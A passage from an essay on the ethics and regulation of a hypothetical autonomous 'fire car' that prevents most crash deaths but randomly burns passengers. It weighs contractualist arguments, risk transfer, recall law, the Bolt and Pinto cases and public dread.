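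A car that can't go faster than 15 miles an hour and never kills anyone would be like the leg vaccine. No one's lost time is as bad as another person's death, so an ex post contractualist would have to choose the slow car for everybody. The person who burns could then complain that everyone should have travelled slowly. That complaint is real, but the victims of today's crashes could make it too, and there are ten times as many of them, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer human driving. Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that if contractualists applied their bans on risky conduct to ordinary activities, they would have to forbid all action. On this view, everyday risks need principles that consider how many people are affected.

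Rüger defends a milder ex post view, and says that Michael Otsuka holds a similar one, on which the strength of a complaint depends on how likely it is that somebody will suffer the harm. If one family buys a fire car, the chance that anyone will burn in it this year is only about one in 70,000. If the whole country switches, somebody will certainly burn, so the complaint has its full force even though no individual's risk has gone up. Frick objects that this is still a form of adding up, because it combines what would happen to different people in different possible futures. Rüger replies that it is unlike adding up headaches, since one actual person suffers the whole loss. Rüger's reply seems right, but it applies equally to human driving, which is just as certain to kill someone.

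In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen suggests counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they live with. The passenger who burns in the fire car and the person who dies in a crash both lose their lives, but the passenger had been living with much less risk.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue against ex ante Pareto in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*. They discuss choices, such as whether to recommend mammograms, where one option gives each person slightly better prospects but leaves those who end up worst off much worse off. They say we should make such choices as we would if we knew what would happen to each person. For the fire car, we would then have a list of the 39,000 people who would die in crashes if we didn't switch and a list of the 3,900 who would burn if we did. The 3,900 would beg us not to switch, and it would be hard to face them. But the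 39,000 would be pleading for their lives too, so we would still have to choose the fire car unless we thought the number of deaths didn't matter at all.

### Random fires and hidden faults

Rüger's own objection is that Frick's verdict depends on what people happen to know. Suppose a computer fault erases the record of which children the gene vaccine can't help. Each child now has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving, so Frick has to approve a vaccine he would have rejected before the fault, even though the same 1,000 children will die.

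Rüger illustrates the problem with a villain who has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He can shoot and kill the hostage in the one box made of ordinary glass, or he can shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but crack and leave them slightly disfigured. You have to choose which, and if you refuse he kills everyone. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist will tell you to spare her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. If a disfigured life is worth 9.5 out of 10, each hostage's expected value is 9.52 if the villain shoots at the strong boxes and 9.62 if he shoots at the weak one. Every hostage would therefore want him to shoot at the weak box, even though this kills one of them to save the others from scars.

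Rüger thinks, plausibly, that no one should die because the boxes are made opaque. If so, a better prospect for each person isn't always enough to justify a policy. But the hostage dies to prevent minor injuries, while the fire car prevents ten times as many deaths as it causes. The villain's choice is more like a fire car offered to a country that has no road deaths and wants it only to save time, or like the evil deity's gift.

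The objection raises the question of what causes the fires. They might be truly random, or they might come from faulty batteries that nobody can detect, which gives riders the same odds. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that complaints should depend on the objective risk, not on what people know. On this view, someone who already owns one of the faulty cars has a full-strength complaint, because that car was always going to burn. Taken strictly, the view could lead us to prefer human-driven traffic that kills far more people, since each of them had only a small objective chance of dying. The timing of the decision would matter, though, because nobody is doomed before the factory makes the batteries.

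Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, also thinks equal odds are not enough, and that we should be able to tell the loser truthfully that the result could easily have gone the other way. We can say that about someone who dies in a random fire, and probably about someone who bought a car with a bad battery, since the car beside it in the showroom might have been fine. We could not say it if the fires started only in cars carrying people with a certain gene, because those people would have escaped only if they themselves had been a little different.

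Random selection makes the fire car somewhat fairer. Nobody picks the victims, and the danger per mile is the same for rich and poor people and for people in Massachusetts and Mississippi, while on today's roads it is far from equal. But a lottery is a fair way to share a loss only if somebody has to bear it. If the maker could prevent the fires for a few dollars a car, the random choice of victims would not excuse failing to do so.

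A crash death is more likely than a death in the fire car to involve wrongdoing. In 2024, crashes involving a drunk driver killed about 3,200 people other than that driver and their passengers. That is nearly as many as the fire car's entire toll, and many of those people died because someone else did something inexcusable. When the fire car burns, nobody has done anything wrong that day. The maker knew that some customers would burn, but it told them so and sold them a car safer than the one they had.

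The argument that avoids adding up lives relies on not knowing who will burn. Suppose one named man were certain to die in the first week and nobody could keep him out of the car. His complaint would be far stronger than that of anyone who missed out on a slightly lower risk, so the switch would be wrong under Frick's theory, and tens of thousands of people a year would go on dying. In a similar case, Frick would rescue a trapped miner even if the same money could cut a hundred other miners' risk of death from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, which would save about two lives. With a thousand other miners, the money would save about twenty, and Frick accepts that at some such number we should let the trapped man die. To reach that conclusion he has to count lives, and he concedes that contractualism needs help from another principle here.

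### When one person's risk goes up

The fire car doesn't make everybody safer. The table compares three people, assuming everyone who now travels in a human-driven car switches to it. The pedestrian's figure is the 8,553 deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users in 2024 divided by the whole population. Someone who never travelled by car would probably walk more than most people and face a higher risk than this figure.

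| Chance of death each year, in a million | Now | With fire cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with the average occupant's risk | 89 | 14 | −75 |
| Very safe driver, with a tenth of that risk | 9 | 14 | +5 |
| Pedestrian who never travels by car | 25 | 0 | −25 |

The very safe driver has a complaint, so ex ante Pareto no longer applies. A utilitarian would add up the changes in risk, while a contractualist who follows Frick would compare the complaints one at a time. Switching raises the very safe driver's risk by 5 in a million, but not switching denies the average driver a reduction of 75 in a million, which is a much stronger complaint. The contractualist comparison therefore still favors the fire car, without combining different people's interests.

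The very safe driver may not lose anything either, because he is also a pedestrian some of the time, and nobody would run him over in a world of fire cars. If he walks even a quarter as much as the average person, the danger he escapes on foot outweighs the danger he takes on in the car. He would be safest, though, if everyone else switched and he kept driving.

### Schoolchildren at a crossing

Unlike the fire car, real autonomous cars can move danger from one person to another. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, each hit by a speeding car that had just run a red light. He expects news of the dead children to get far more attention than news of the lives saved,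 and thinks it should.

A utilitarian would have to accept these cars if the only alternative were today's roads. Even if a child's death counts twice because a child loses more years of life, 10,000 such deaths count as 20,000, which is half the present toll. Comparing individual complaints one at a time gives the opposite answer. With roughly 50 million schoolchildren in the country, each would face a yearly risk of about 200 in a million at the crossing. This is more than twice the 89 in a million that the average driver would escape, and the children would gain much less as passengers. Comparing complaints this way therefore lets us reject Koopman's cars and still accept the fire car.

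His case also includes reckless driving and child victims, so a person's horror at it doesn't show that they object to risk transfer, in which total risk falls but rises for some identifiable group. In another of his examples, without those complications, affluent robotaxi riders face no risk while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. Total deaths fall, because three times the 7,522 pedestrians who died in 2022 is a little over half the total of 40,000.

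Frick's comparison of complaints might allow this change, because the average pedestrian's risk would rise by about 50 in a million, which is less than the rider gains. But it would forbid the change if someone walked twice as much as average, because their risk would rise by about 100 in a million. Neither calculation considers that the riders get the benefit while pedestrians bear the added risk. Koopman would make risk transfer a separate test: an autonomous car must not substantially increase the danger to an identifiable group of road users, however many lives it saves elsewhere. This is a sensible rule for real cars, as long as small increases don't count as substantial. Otherwise a tiny increase for one small group could block a change that saved thousands of lives.

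Risk transfer can happen without anyone intending it. Goodall describes a patent in which an autonomous car driving between a large lorry and a small car moves closer to the small car, because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and lorry drivers slightly fewer, and no one would have asked them. Risk can also shift from other road users to the autonomous car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) found that if an autonomous car took on 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk, it could lower the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Designers therefore have to decide how much danger passengers should accept for the sake of strangers. The makers of the fire car don't face that question, because its passengers can't make anyone else safer by accepting more danger.

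In Koopman's case, deaths fall from 40,000 to 40, but all 40 are horrific. If the danger is spread evenly, practically everyone's risk goes down, so nobody can complain of risk transfer, and the objection has to be to the way people die. Koopman adds that if a human driver had done these things, people would assume he meant to kill. That apparent intent may be what makes the deaths so hard to accept, and the fire car doesn't seem to have it. To reject Koopman's cars because of how people die, someone would have to consider the horrific deaths a thousand times as bad as ordinary ones, whereas six to ten times as bad would be enough to reject the fire car.

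### A preference about how to die

Suppose an adult understands all this, has an average risk of dying in a crash, and still won't get into the fire car. She says she would rather have a larger chance of dying in a crash than a smaller chance of burning alive. This isn't irrational in itself. Rational choice theory requires her to weigh outcomes consistently, but doesn't determine how bad she should consider each one. If she considers burning alive seven times as bad as dying in a crash, she is right to refuse.

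Caution alone doesn't justify her choice. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) points out that people differ in how much risk they will accept, and argues that some could reasonably reject a limit that suits others. But a cautious person wants a smaller chance of the worst outcome. If all deaths are equally bad, the fire car offers that, and the more cautious she is, the more she should like it. Caution supports refusing the car only if burning is worse than dying in a crash. Even then, driving wouldn't remove the danger of burning, because crashed cars sometimes catch fire with people trapped inside.

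We can check whether she means it by making the chances large enough to imagine. Would she choose a one in 16 chance of dying in a crash over a one in 100 chance of dying in a fire? The ratio is the same as before. I suspect many people who refuse the fire car at one in 70,000 would accept the fire risk here, because a one in 16 chance of death is frightening whatever the cause. Those people are probably misjudging small probabilities. Someone who still chooses the higher risk of a crash has a real preference about how to die, and other people should respect it as they would respect a patient's decision to turn down a treatment that would probably prolong her life.

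A person may be entitled to refuse the safer car even if refusing is a mistake. People ride motorcycles and climb mountains, and we usually think it is enough to tell them the odds. A parent has less freedom when choosing for a child. A four-year-old has no considered view about fire and crashes, so the parent should be guided by the child's chances of survival, unless the child would be terrified in the car.

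### Danger to other people

A person who refuses the fire car and drives instead endangers everyone she passes as well as herself, whereas motorcyclists mostly endanger themselves. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey argue that driving will become wrong once autonomous cars are as easy to buy as ordinary ones, cost about the same, work as well for getting around, and impose less risk on others. Their main premise is that if two equally good ways of doing something cost about the same, we must not choose the one that imposes a significantly higher risk of death and injury on other people. They think an increase of even 5 or 10 per cent is significant when it affects a large population.

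They support this with the example of drunk driving. A drunk driver does wrong because he puts other people in more danger than he would if he were sober, when he could have avoided this without giving up much. They argue that someone who drives when a safer autonomous car is available does wrong for the same kind of reason, though they don't claim that sober driving is as dangerous as drunk driving. The sober driver often has less excuse, since he could take the autonomous car without waiting to sober up. They consider losing the pleasure of driving only a modest sacrifice, and people who enjoy it can go to a racetrack.

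Bhargava and Berkey consider the objection that a sober driver, unlike a drunk one, is using the car properly. They reply that unnecessary danger is no better when it comes from using a product as intended. They seem right about whether the act is wrong, though a sober driver who has never thought about the danger is surely less to blame than a drunk one.

The argument is especially strong for the fire car, which poses no danger to people outside it. If we spread the 8,553 deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users evenly over all the miles driven, a car travelling 12,000 miles a year has about a one in 32,000 chance of being involved in one. Some of those victims were at fault, and lorries account for some of the deaths. Even so, a typical driver who refuses a one in 70,000 chance of burning may be imposing about twice that risk on strangers. That is much harder to justify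 than risking her own life, which she is entitled to do.

Bhargava and Berkey don't think people must always take the option that is safest for others. They say that driving a large SUV isn't necessarily wrong, partly because it protects the people inside. The duty to use an autonomous car therefore holds only if the car is no more dangerous for its passengers than driving themselves would be. The fire car easily meets that condition for an average driver, but not for the very safe driver in the table. If he is also a tenth as dangerous to pedestrians as the average driver, switching to the fire car would raise his own risk of dying by 5 in a million and lower the risk to other people by about 3 in a million, and hardly anyone would say he must switch.

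Fear can also count as a burden, since Bhargava and Berkey include anything that sets back a person's interests. Someone who would spend every journey in terror of burning would lose far more than the pleasure of driving, so their argument would not require her to ride. It applies much more strongly to someone who finds the idea of fire unpleasant and would rather drive. Neither person does anything wrong by refusing the car if they take the bus or stay at home, since the wrong, if there is one, is in driving instead.

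Bhargava and Berkey go further and compare a ban on selling new human-driven cars with compulsory vaccination. Some people oppose compulsory vaccination because they think the state shouldn't force anyone to take on a new kind of risk, even to avoid a larger one. Bhargava and Berkey think this objection fails for autonomous cars, because passengers would face the same kinds of risk as drivers, but at lower levels. Passengers in the fire car, however, would escape the danger of crashing but face a new danger of random fire. A person could therefore agree that driving has become wrong and still think the government has no right to make anyone ride in a fire car.

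## From private refusal to public permission

A person who would never ride in the fire car may still get to vote on whether other people can. They might vote to allow it, because people often approve of cars they wouldn't want for themselves. Regulators use safety standards that have little to do with what anyone would buy.

### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Science* in 2016, shows that people can approve of a kind of car without wanting to buy it. In the first of its six studies, 182 Americans considered an autonomous car that had to kill either ten pedestrians or its passenger, and 76 per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They also rated how manufacturers should program such cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Approval depended on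 how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second study, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

In the third study, 259 people imagined riding with a relative or another companion. Even with a family member in the car, they rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. But on a scale from 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In the fourth study, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that killed its passenger to save ten others got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

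On average, people didn't support legally enforcing the sacrifice in any scenario, although they objected less when the law applied to algorithms than when it applied to human drivers. In the last study, the median likelihood of buying an autonomous car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. The researchers warned that a law requiring self-sacrifice could delay adoption enough to cause more deaths than it prevented. Participants earned 25 cents each and had no such car to buy, so the gap, which appeared repeatedly, matters more than the exact figures.

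The average buyer of the fire car makes no such sacrifice, so a government wouldn't need a law to stop people free-riding on their neighbours' cars. But the warning about delay still applies. If officials refused to license the car until its maker had eliminated the fires, people would keep dying in crashes in the meantime.

### A positive balance of risks

Germany's transport minister asked the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) for guidelines on autonomous cars. A former constitutional judge led its fourteen members, who included philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They concluded that a government can justify licensing automated cars only if the cars are likely to cause less harm than human drivers, a condition they called "a positive balance of risks". If the cars meet it, the commission said, dangers that the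 technology can't avoid are no reason to keep them off the road.

The fire car has a strongly positive balance, with about a tenth of the deaths. It is less clear whether its fires are unavoidable, because the thought experiment doesn't specify what causes them. The commission compared the problem with airbags. In its view, a death from an airbag that inflates improperly is a wrong, but the maker should not be liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect to reduce the risk. The commission also wanted makers to keep improving cars they had already sold. A company that left a battery fault alone because its cars were safer than human drivers, even though the fault was cheap to fix, would not meet these standards.

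Airbags show how a government can handle a safety device that kills. Frontal airbags killed about 290 Americans in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children, while saving thousands of lives. NHTSA continued to require airbags but let carmakers reduce the force of inflation and let some owners install an off switch. Because the design could be changed, nobody had to choose permanently between the original airbag and none. Most of the deaths came from the older designs.

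The commission would let people buy the fire car but would probably oppose making them use it. It argued that a general gain in safety doesn't justify compulsory automation, because people are entitled to turn down a technology and may enjoy driving. Yet it also cited compulsory vaccination as a policy that is in everyone's interest before anyone knows whom it will harm. If that justifies compulsory vaccination, the commission needs a better reason than the pleasure of driving to treat autonomous cars differently, since human drivers, like unvaccinated people, endanger others.

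Another of the commission's rules gives some weight to public fear. The commission decided that automated driving is justifiable only if attacks or weaknesses in the system would not do enough harm to permanently destroy public confidence in road transport. It was thinking mainly of hacking, but someone could argue that random fires are such a weakness. They would need evidence that people had lost confidence in road transport as a whole, not just that people feared one model of car.

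### Unreasonable risk

American regulators rely more on recalls. *Regulating Robotaxis* explains that carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, while European authorities check vehicles before companies can sell them. NHTSA also finds it easier to investigate and recall cars than to write new rules. A car that sometimes caught fire spontaneously could therefore go on sale in the United States before any official had considered whether the fires were acceptable.

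The fire car probably wouldn't stay on the market. Federal law lets NHTSA order a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In a 1977 case about General Motors cars whose carburettors leaked fuel and started engine fires, a federal appeals court held that a defect is related to safety if it causes something as dangerous as a sudden engine fire and more fires are likely. The court didn't require the government to show that the cars were more dangerous overall than other cars. The same ruling would apply to the maker of the fire car, and its published death rate would prove that more fires were coming.

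Koopman describes the opposite case, a city where every car is autonomous and drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The roads might become much more dangerous, because most human drivers are older and safer. But the cars might have no particular fault to repair, so investigators would have nothing to recall. As he points out, regulators don't usually recall a car just because it crashes more often than others.

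The two standards lead to different verdicts because they use different baselines. Positive risk balance uses human driving as the baseline, and the fire car is much safer than that. A recall uses the same car after a repair, which would prevent every death by fire. Both verdicts can be correct if the repair exists. If it doesn't, a recall that takes the cars away will send their owners back to driving, and more of them will die.

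### The careful and competent driver

Section 2 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles. These must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes the roads safer than they would otherwise be. In draft principles published in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport proposes judging a car mostly by its behaviour, such as how well it anticipates hazards, obeys traffic law and treats vulnerable road users.

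The fire car drives perfectly, so it should easily pass a test of its driving. But officials would also have to approve the vehicle itself, and they would probably reject it. United Nations rules on electric vehicles, for example, require a warning about five minutes before an overheating battery endangers people in the cabin, and the fire car gives no warning. Under the draft principles, makers should also minimise the risk to occupants, so even a regulator who applied only these principles might object to a preventable fire.

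Fire deaths would matter more if officials compared death rates, because British roads are much safer than American ones. In 2023 they killed 1,624 people over about 334 billion miles, or 0.49 per 100 million miles. The fire car's rate of 0.119 is only about four times better. Roughly 725 of the people who died were in cars, which covered about 250 billion miles, or 0.29 deaths per 100 million. If careful and competent drivers face half the average danger, as sober, belted Americans roughly do, their rate would be

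0.29 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.145 deaths per 100 million miles

and the fire car would be only about 18 per cent safer for the people inside. The real margin is probably larger, because drink and unbelted driving do less to raise the British average. Still, a car that looks ten times safer than human driving in one country can be only slightly safer than a good driver in another.

The department decided against a numerical target, partly because British trials are too small to show whether a car meets one. It plans to check the fleet's safety record every year instead. That is reasonable for driving behaviour, which examiners can test on a track, but a track test would almost certainly miss a fire risk of one death a year for every 70,000 cars.

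| Standard | Fire car | Koopman's cars that drive like 18-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Passes | Probably fails |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Fails, because the fires are an identifiable defect | Can pass, because there is no single fault to repair |
| Careful and competent driver | Passes on driving, but would probably fail vehicle approval | Fails |

Koopman thinks an autonomous car should have to meet several standards, including positive risk balance and the absence of unreasonable risk, and that a very good result on one should not excuse a failure on another. He accepts that this might save somewhat fewer lives at first. For the fire car, though, the difference could be about 35,000 lives a year, which is too many to give up for a rule about defects. His approach makes more sense when a company can repair the fault within months.

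He also wants officials to count deaths per person as well as per mile, because cheap autonomous travel could lead people to travel more or give up safer trains and buses. That could reverse a small safety gain, but probably not the fire car's, because people would have to travel about ten times as far before it killed as many as human driving does now.

### The Chevrolet Bolt

The Chevrolet Bolt is an electric car that sometimes caught fire because of a battery fault, often while parked. The first recall by General Motors (GM), in November 2020, covered 50,932 cars in the United States, but the repairs didn't always work. NHTSA's *GM Issues New Recall, Safety Instructions for 2017-19 Chevrolet Bolt Vehicles* (2021) mentions one fire after an interim repair and two after a repair meant to be final.

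In August 2021 GM extended the recall to every Bolt it had made. GM's *General Motors to Recall Additional Bolt EVs* lists 9,335 more cars from the 2019 model year and 63,683 from 2020 to 2022. Green Car Reports put the total at more than 140,000 in North America. By that autumn GM had confirmed about a dozen fires. A few people had inhaled smoke, but nobody had died.

While they waited for new battery modules, owners were told to limit charging to 90 per cent, avoid letting the range fall below 70 miles, and park outside straight after charging. NHTSA's *GM Expands Recall, All Chevrolet Bolt Vehicles Now Recalled* advised them to keep the car away from buildings and not to charge it overnight. They could still drive it. The advice was meant mostly to protect people asleep in the house, who had less chance of escaping than someone at the wheel.

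If the average Bolt had been in use for two years, a dozen fires among 140,000 cars would be about one fire a year for every 23,000 cars. That is roughly three times the rate at which the fire car kills someone, though the Bolt fires killed no one. Regulators and GM still treated the fires as unacceptable, and GM didn't try to excuse them by citing crash deaths.

The recall cost about $2 billion, or roughly $14,000 a car, and the battery supplier LG paid most of it. For comparison, the fire car kills about one person per 7,000 cars over ten years. Using the $9.4 million that the US Department of Transportation once assigned to preventing a death, a repair that stopped all the fires would be worth

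$9,400,000 ÷ 7,000 ≈ $1,340 per car

GM and LG spent about ten times as much per car to deal with fires that had killed nobody. Some of the money bought owners a new battery with a longer warranty, and the companies also had reputations to protect. But the sum suggests that officials and companies give fires far more weight than they would if they considered only expected deaths.

### The Ford Pinto

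In the best-known story about cars that burned, Ford knew that the fuel tank of its small Pinto could rupture in a rear-end collision, but left it unchanged after calculating that compensating burned customers would be cheaper than an $11 repair. The supposed proof is a Ford memo that compared $137 million in repair costs with $49.5 million in benefits, including $200,000 for each of 180 deaths prevented. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* claimed that at least 500 people had burned to death in Pintos.

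The law professor Gary Schwartz examined the record in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford wrote the memo after the Pinto went on sale, for NHTSA, which was considering a new rule. The memo was about fuel leaks when cars roll over, and it covered cars and light trucks from the whole American industry. The $200,000 figure came from NHTSA. In the most famous Pinto trial, the judge didn't allow the memo as evidence for punitive damages, so it can't explain the jury's award of $125 million, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

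NHTSA had counted 27 deaths in fires after rear-end crashes. Schwartz found that the Pinto's overall death rate was about average for a small car, and lower than that of some popular imports. But he also noted that the Pinto did worse than similar cars in rear-end fires, and that evidence at the trial showed Ford had passed over inexpensive changes that would have protected the fuel tank.

Ford recalled about 1.5 million Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats in 1978, under pressure from NHTSA. The Pinto's ordinary overall safety record didn't prevent the recall, because the car had a particular fault that Ford could repair. The fire car would have a far better overall record than the Pinto, but if an $11 part could stop the fires, its maker would have no better excuse than Ford for leaving it out.

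### Punishing a company for doing the sums

A company that wants to behave responsibly has to estimate how many people its product will kill and how much it would cost to save them, but juries may punish it for doing so. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi gave nearly 500 adults a case about a carmaker whose faulty electrical systems had caused fatal fires. In some versions, but not others, the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save.

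People awarded more in punitive damages when the company had done the analysis. Awards also tended to be larger when the company had put a higher value on each life. Viscusi thought this figure might act as an anchor, because jurors who wanted to teach the company a lesson would pick a sum well above it. Companies could learn from such verdicts not to study the risk, or at least not to write anything down.

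The jurors have a reasonable defence, because the law usually treats knowingly causing harm as worse than causing it carelessly, and a written analysis proves that the company knew. The participants also read a short summary and answered without hearing lawyers or discussing the case. But punishing a company for knowing about a danger makes sense only if it should have removed that danger. Valuing its customers' lives more highly is not a good reason to punish it more.

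The fire car's maker can't claim ignorance of the car's death rate, because everyone knows it. If no repair existed, the maker could tell a jury that the alternative was a more dangerous car. If it had turned down a $1,000 repair, its decision would have been wrong by the government's valuation of a life. If it had turned down a $5,000 repair, it could defend the decision with the same kind of cost-benefit calculation that made Viscusi's participants angry.

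### The cost of waiting

Refusing to permit a car until it is nearly perfect also leads to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing autonomous cars when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They modelled hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. Allowing the cars early saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

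Early release helps in the model because cars that are only slightly safer still prevent some deaths, and driving them on real roads can help engineers improve them sooner. Waiting is better only under unusual conditions, for example if the cars improve almost as fast without being on the road and people then adopt the better version very quickly.

The model assumes that officials can tell when a car is 10 per cent safer. Kalra's earlier work with Paddock showed that a company would need billions of miles of driving to demonstrate a 10 per cent lower death rate. People must also be willing to use such a car, and only 11 per cent of respondents in Shariff and colleagues' survey were. The model did not simulate a backlash in which early deaths turned the public against autonomous cars for years.

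A backlash could reverse the result even for the fire car. Suppose engineers need ten years to build a version that never burns. If the original does a tenth of all driving during those years, it saves about 3,500 lives a year, or 35,000 in total. But suppose ten years of fires also make people so suspicious that everyone switches to the new version a year later. That delay would lead to about 39,000 more deaths, slightly more than the number of lives the early start saved.

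Nobody knows whether fires would cause such a delay. The early start might instead get people used to autonomous cars, and would then save even more lives.

Britain's Department for Transport faced a milder version of this choice. It decided against requiring automated vehicles to be safer than careful and competent drivers because it expected a stricter standard to delay vehicles that could save lives. Its consultation also cites research by DG Cities, an urban innovation company, suggesting that a stricter standard could significantly increase public support. Getting the vehicles onto the road sooner under a lower standard would save few lives if people refused to use them.

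### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, and the day after that another had tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department called the repeated intrusions into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that there had been no collisions or injuries.

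*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides nationwide in May after similar incidents, then brought them back gradually from late July. The department found that the cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes. After the November ban, Waymo again stopped driverless freeway rides in every city, but kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) explains that Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before the rides resume.

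Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the comparison leaves out freeways, so it can't show that the cars were safer where California banned them, even if the ban could look like a reaction to a few alarming videos. The department had reason to act without waiting for a death, because Waymo had already tried and failed to repair a specific fault, and the people most at risk were construction workers who hadn't chosen to ride in a robotaxi.

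The restriction was also narrow. Waymo could keep running on city streets, so most of its passengers didn't have to go back to human drivers. A regulator couldn't restrict the fire car this way, because its fires are equally likely on any road. It would have to accept the fires or ban the car everywhere, and a ban would send all of the car's passengers back to human drivers.

Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, thinks robotaxis will need to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. He also thinks companies would earn more trust by admitting what their cars can't do, including how much they depend on remote staff. The fire car's maker could follow that advice fully by publishing the car's death rate, and people might respect its honesty but still refuse to get in.

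### Whether policy should follow dread

Suppose most voters understood the fire car's record and still wanted to ban it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that governments should respect people's values but not their mistakes about facts. A government that gives in to probability neglect can spend heavily on small risks while ignoring large ones. Sunstein therefore wants officials to check public demands against expert cost-benefit analysis.

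Under Sunstein's approach, officials should count people's fear as a cost if information can't calm them, because being afraid is unpleasant. The fire car could save 35,000 lives every year. At $9.4 million each, those lives are worth about $330 billion, or nearly $1,000 for every American. A ban would pass Sunstein's test only if the distress of living in a country with fire cars were that large each year, averaged over all Americans, including those who never rode in one.

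Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and two colleagues answered Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* (2006). They argued that people's fears often reflect their ideas about how society should work. People who value equality, for example, tend to worry more about industrial pollution than people who value individual freedom and established authority. An expert who dismisses these fears as errors may be overruling people's values without admitting it. Slovic had long argued that the public's idea of risk is richer than the experts' because it includes things such as consent, fairness and control, which a count of deaths leaves out.

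Sunstein replied the same year in *Misfearing*. He accepted that culture affects some disputes about risk but thought that ordinary errors explain many others. He also thought that values can't make a false belief about a danger true. The disagreement is partly about evidence, since it is often hard to tell whether a person fears nuclear power because of their values or because they overestimate the chance of an accident.

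The fire car makes it easier to separate factual mistakes from values, because its death rate is given. A voter who wants to ban it because they think it kills more people than human driving has made a factual mistake, which Slovic and Kahan don't need to defend. Another voter might know the figures and still object that a company shouldn't profit from a machine that burns a predictable number of its customers. That objection expresses a value that a cost-benefit analysis would miss if it counted only deaths.

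But recognising the value doesn't settle how much it should count. Suppose officials treated each fire death as twice as bad as a crash death, which is about the most the studies of dread support. The fire car's 3,900 deaths would count as 7,800, still only a fifth of the present toll. To justify a ban, voters' values would have to be a veto that no number of lives could outweigh. Few people would defend that to the families of those who died in crashes, and a ban would also stop people who don't share the fear from protecting themselves.

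Slovic and Kahan have a stronger case on decisions short of a ban. Even if someone's wish not to burn is a poor reason to keep others out of the car, it is a good reason not to force that person into it, and a reason to spend more on preventing the fires. If officials doubled the value they place on preventing a fire death, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive has done for cancer deaths, they could require a repair costing up to about $2,700 a car instead of $1,340, and let people keep using the car until the repair was ready.
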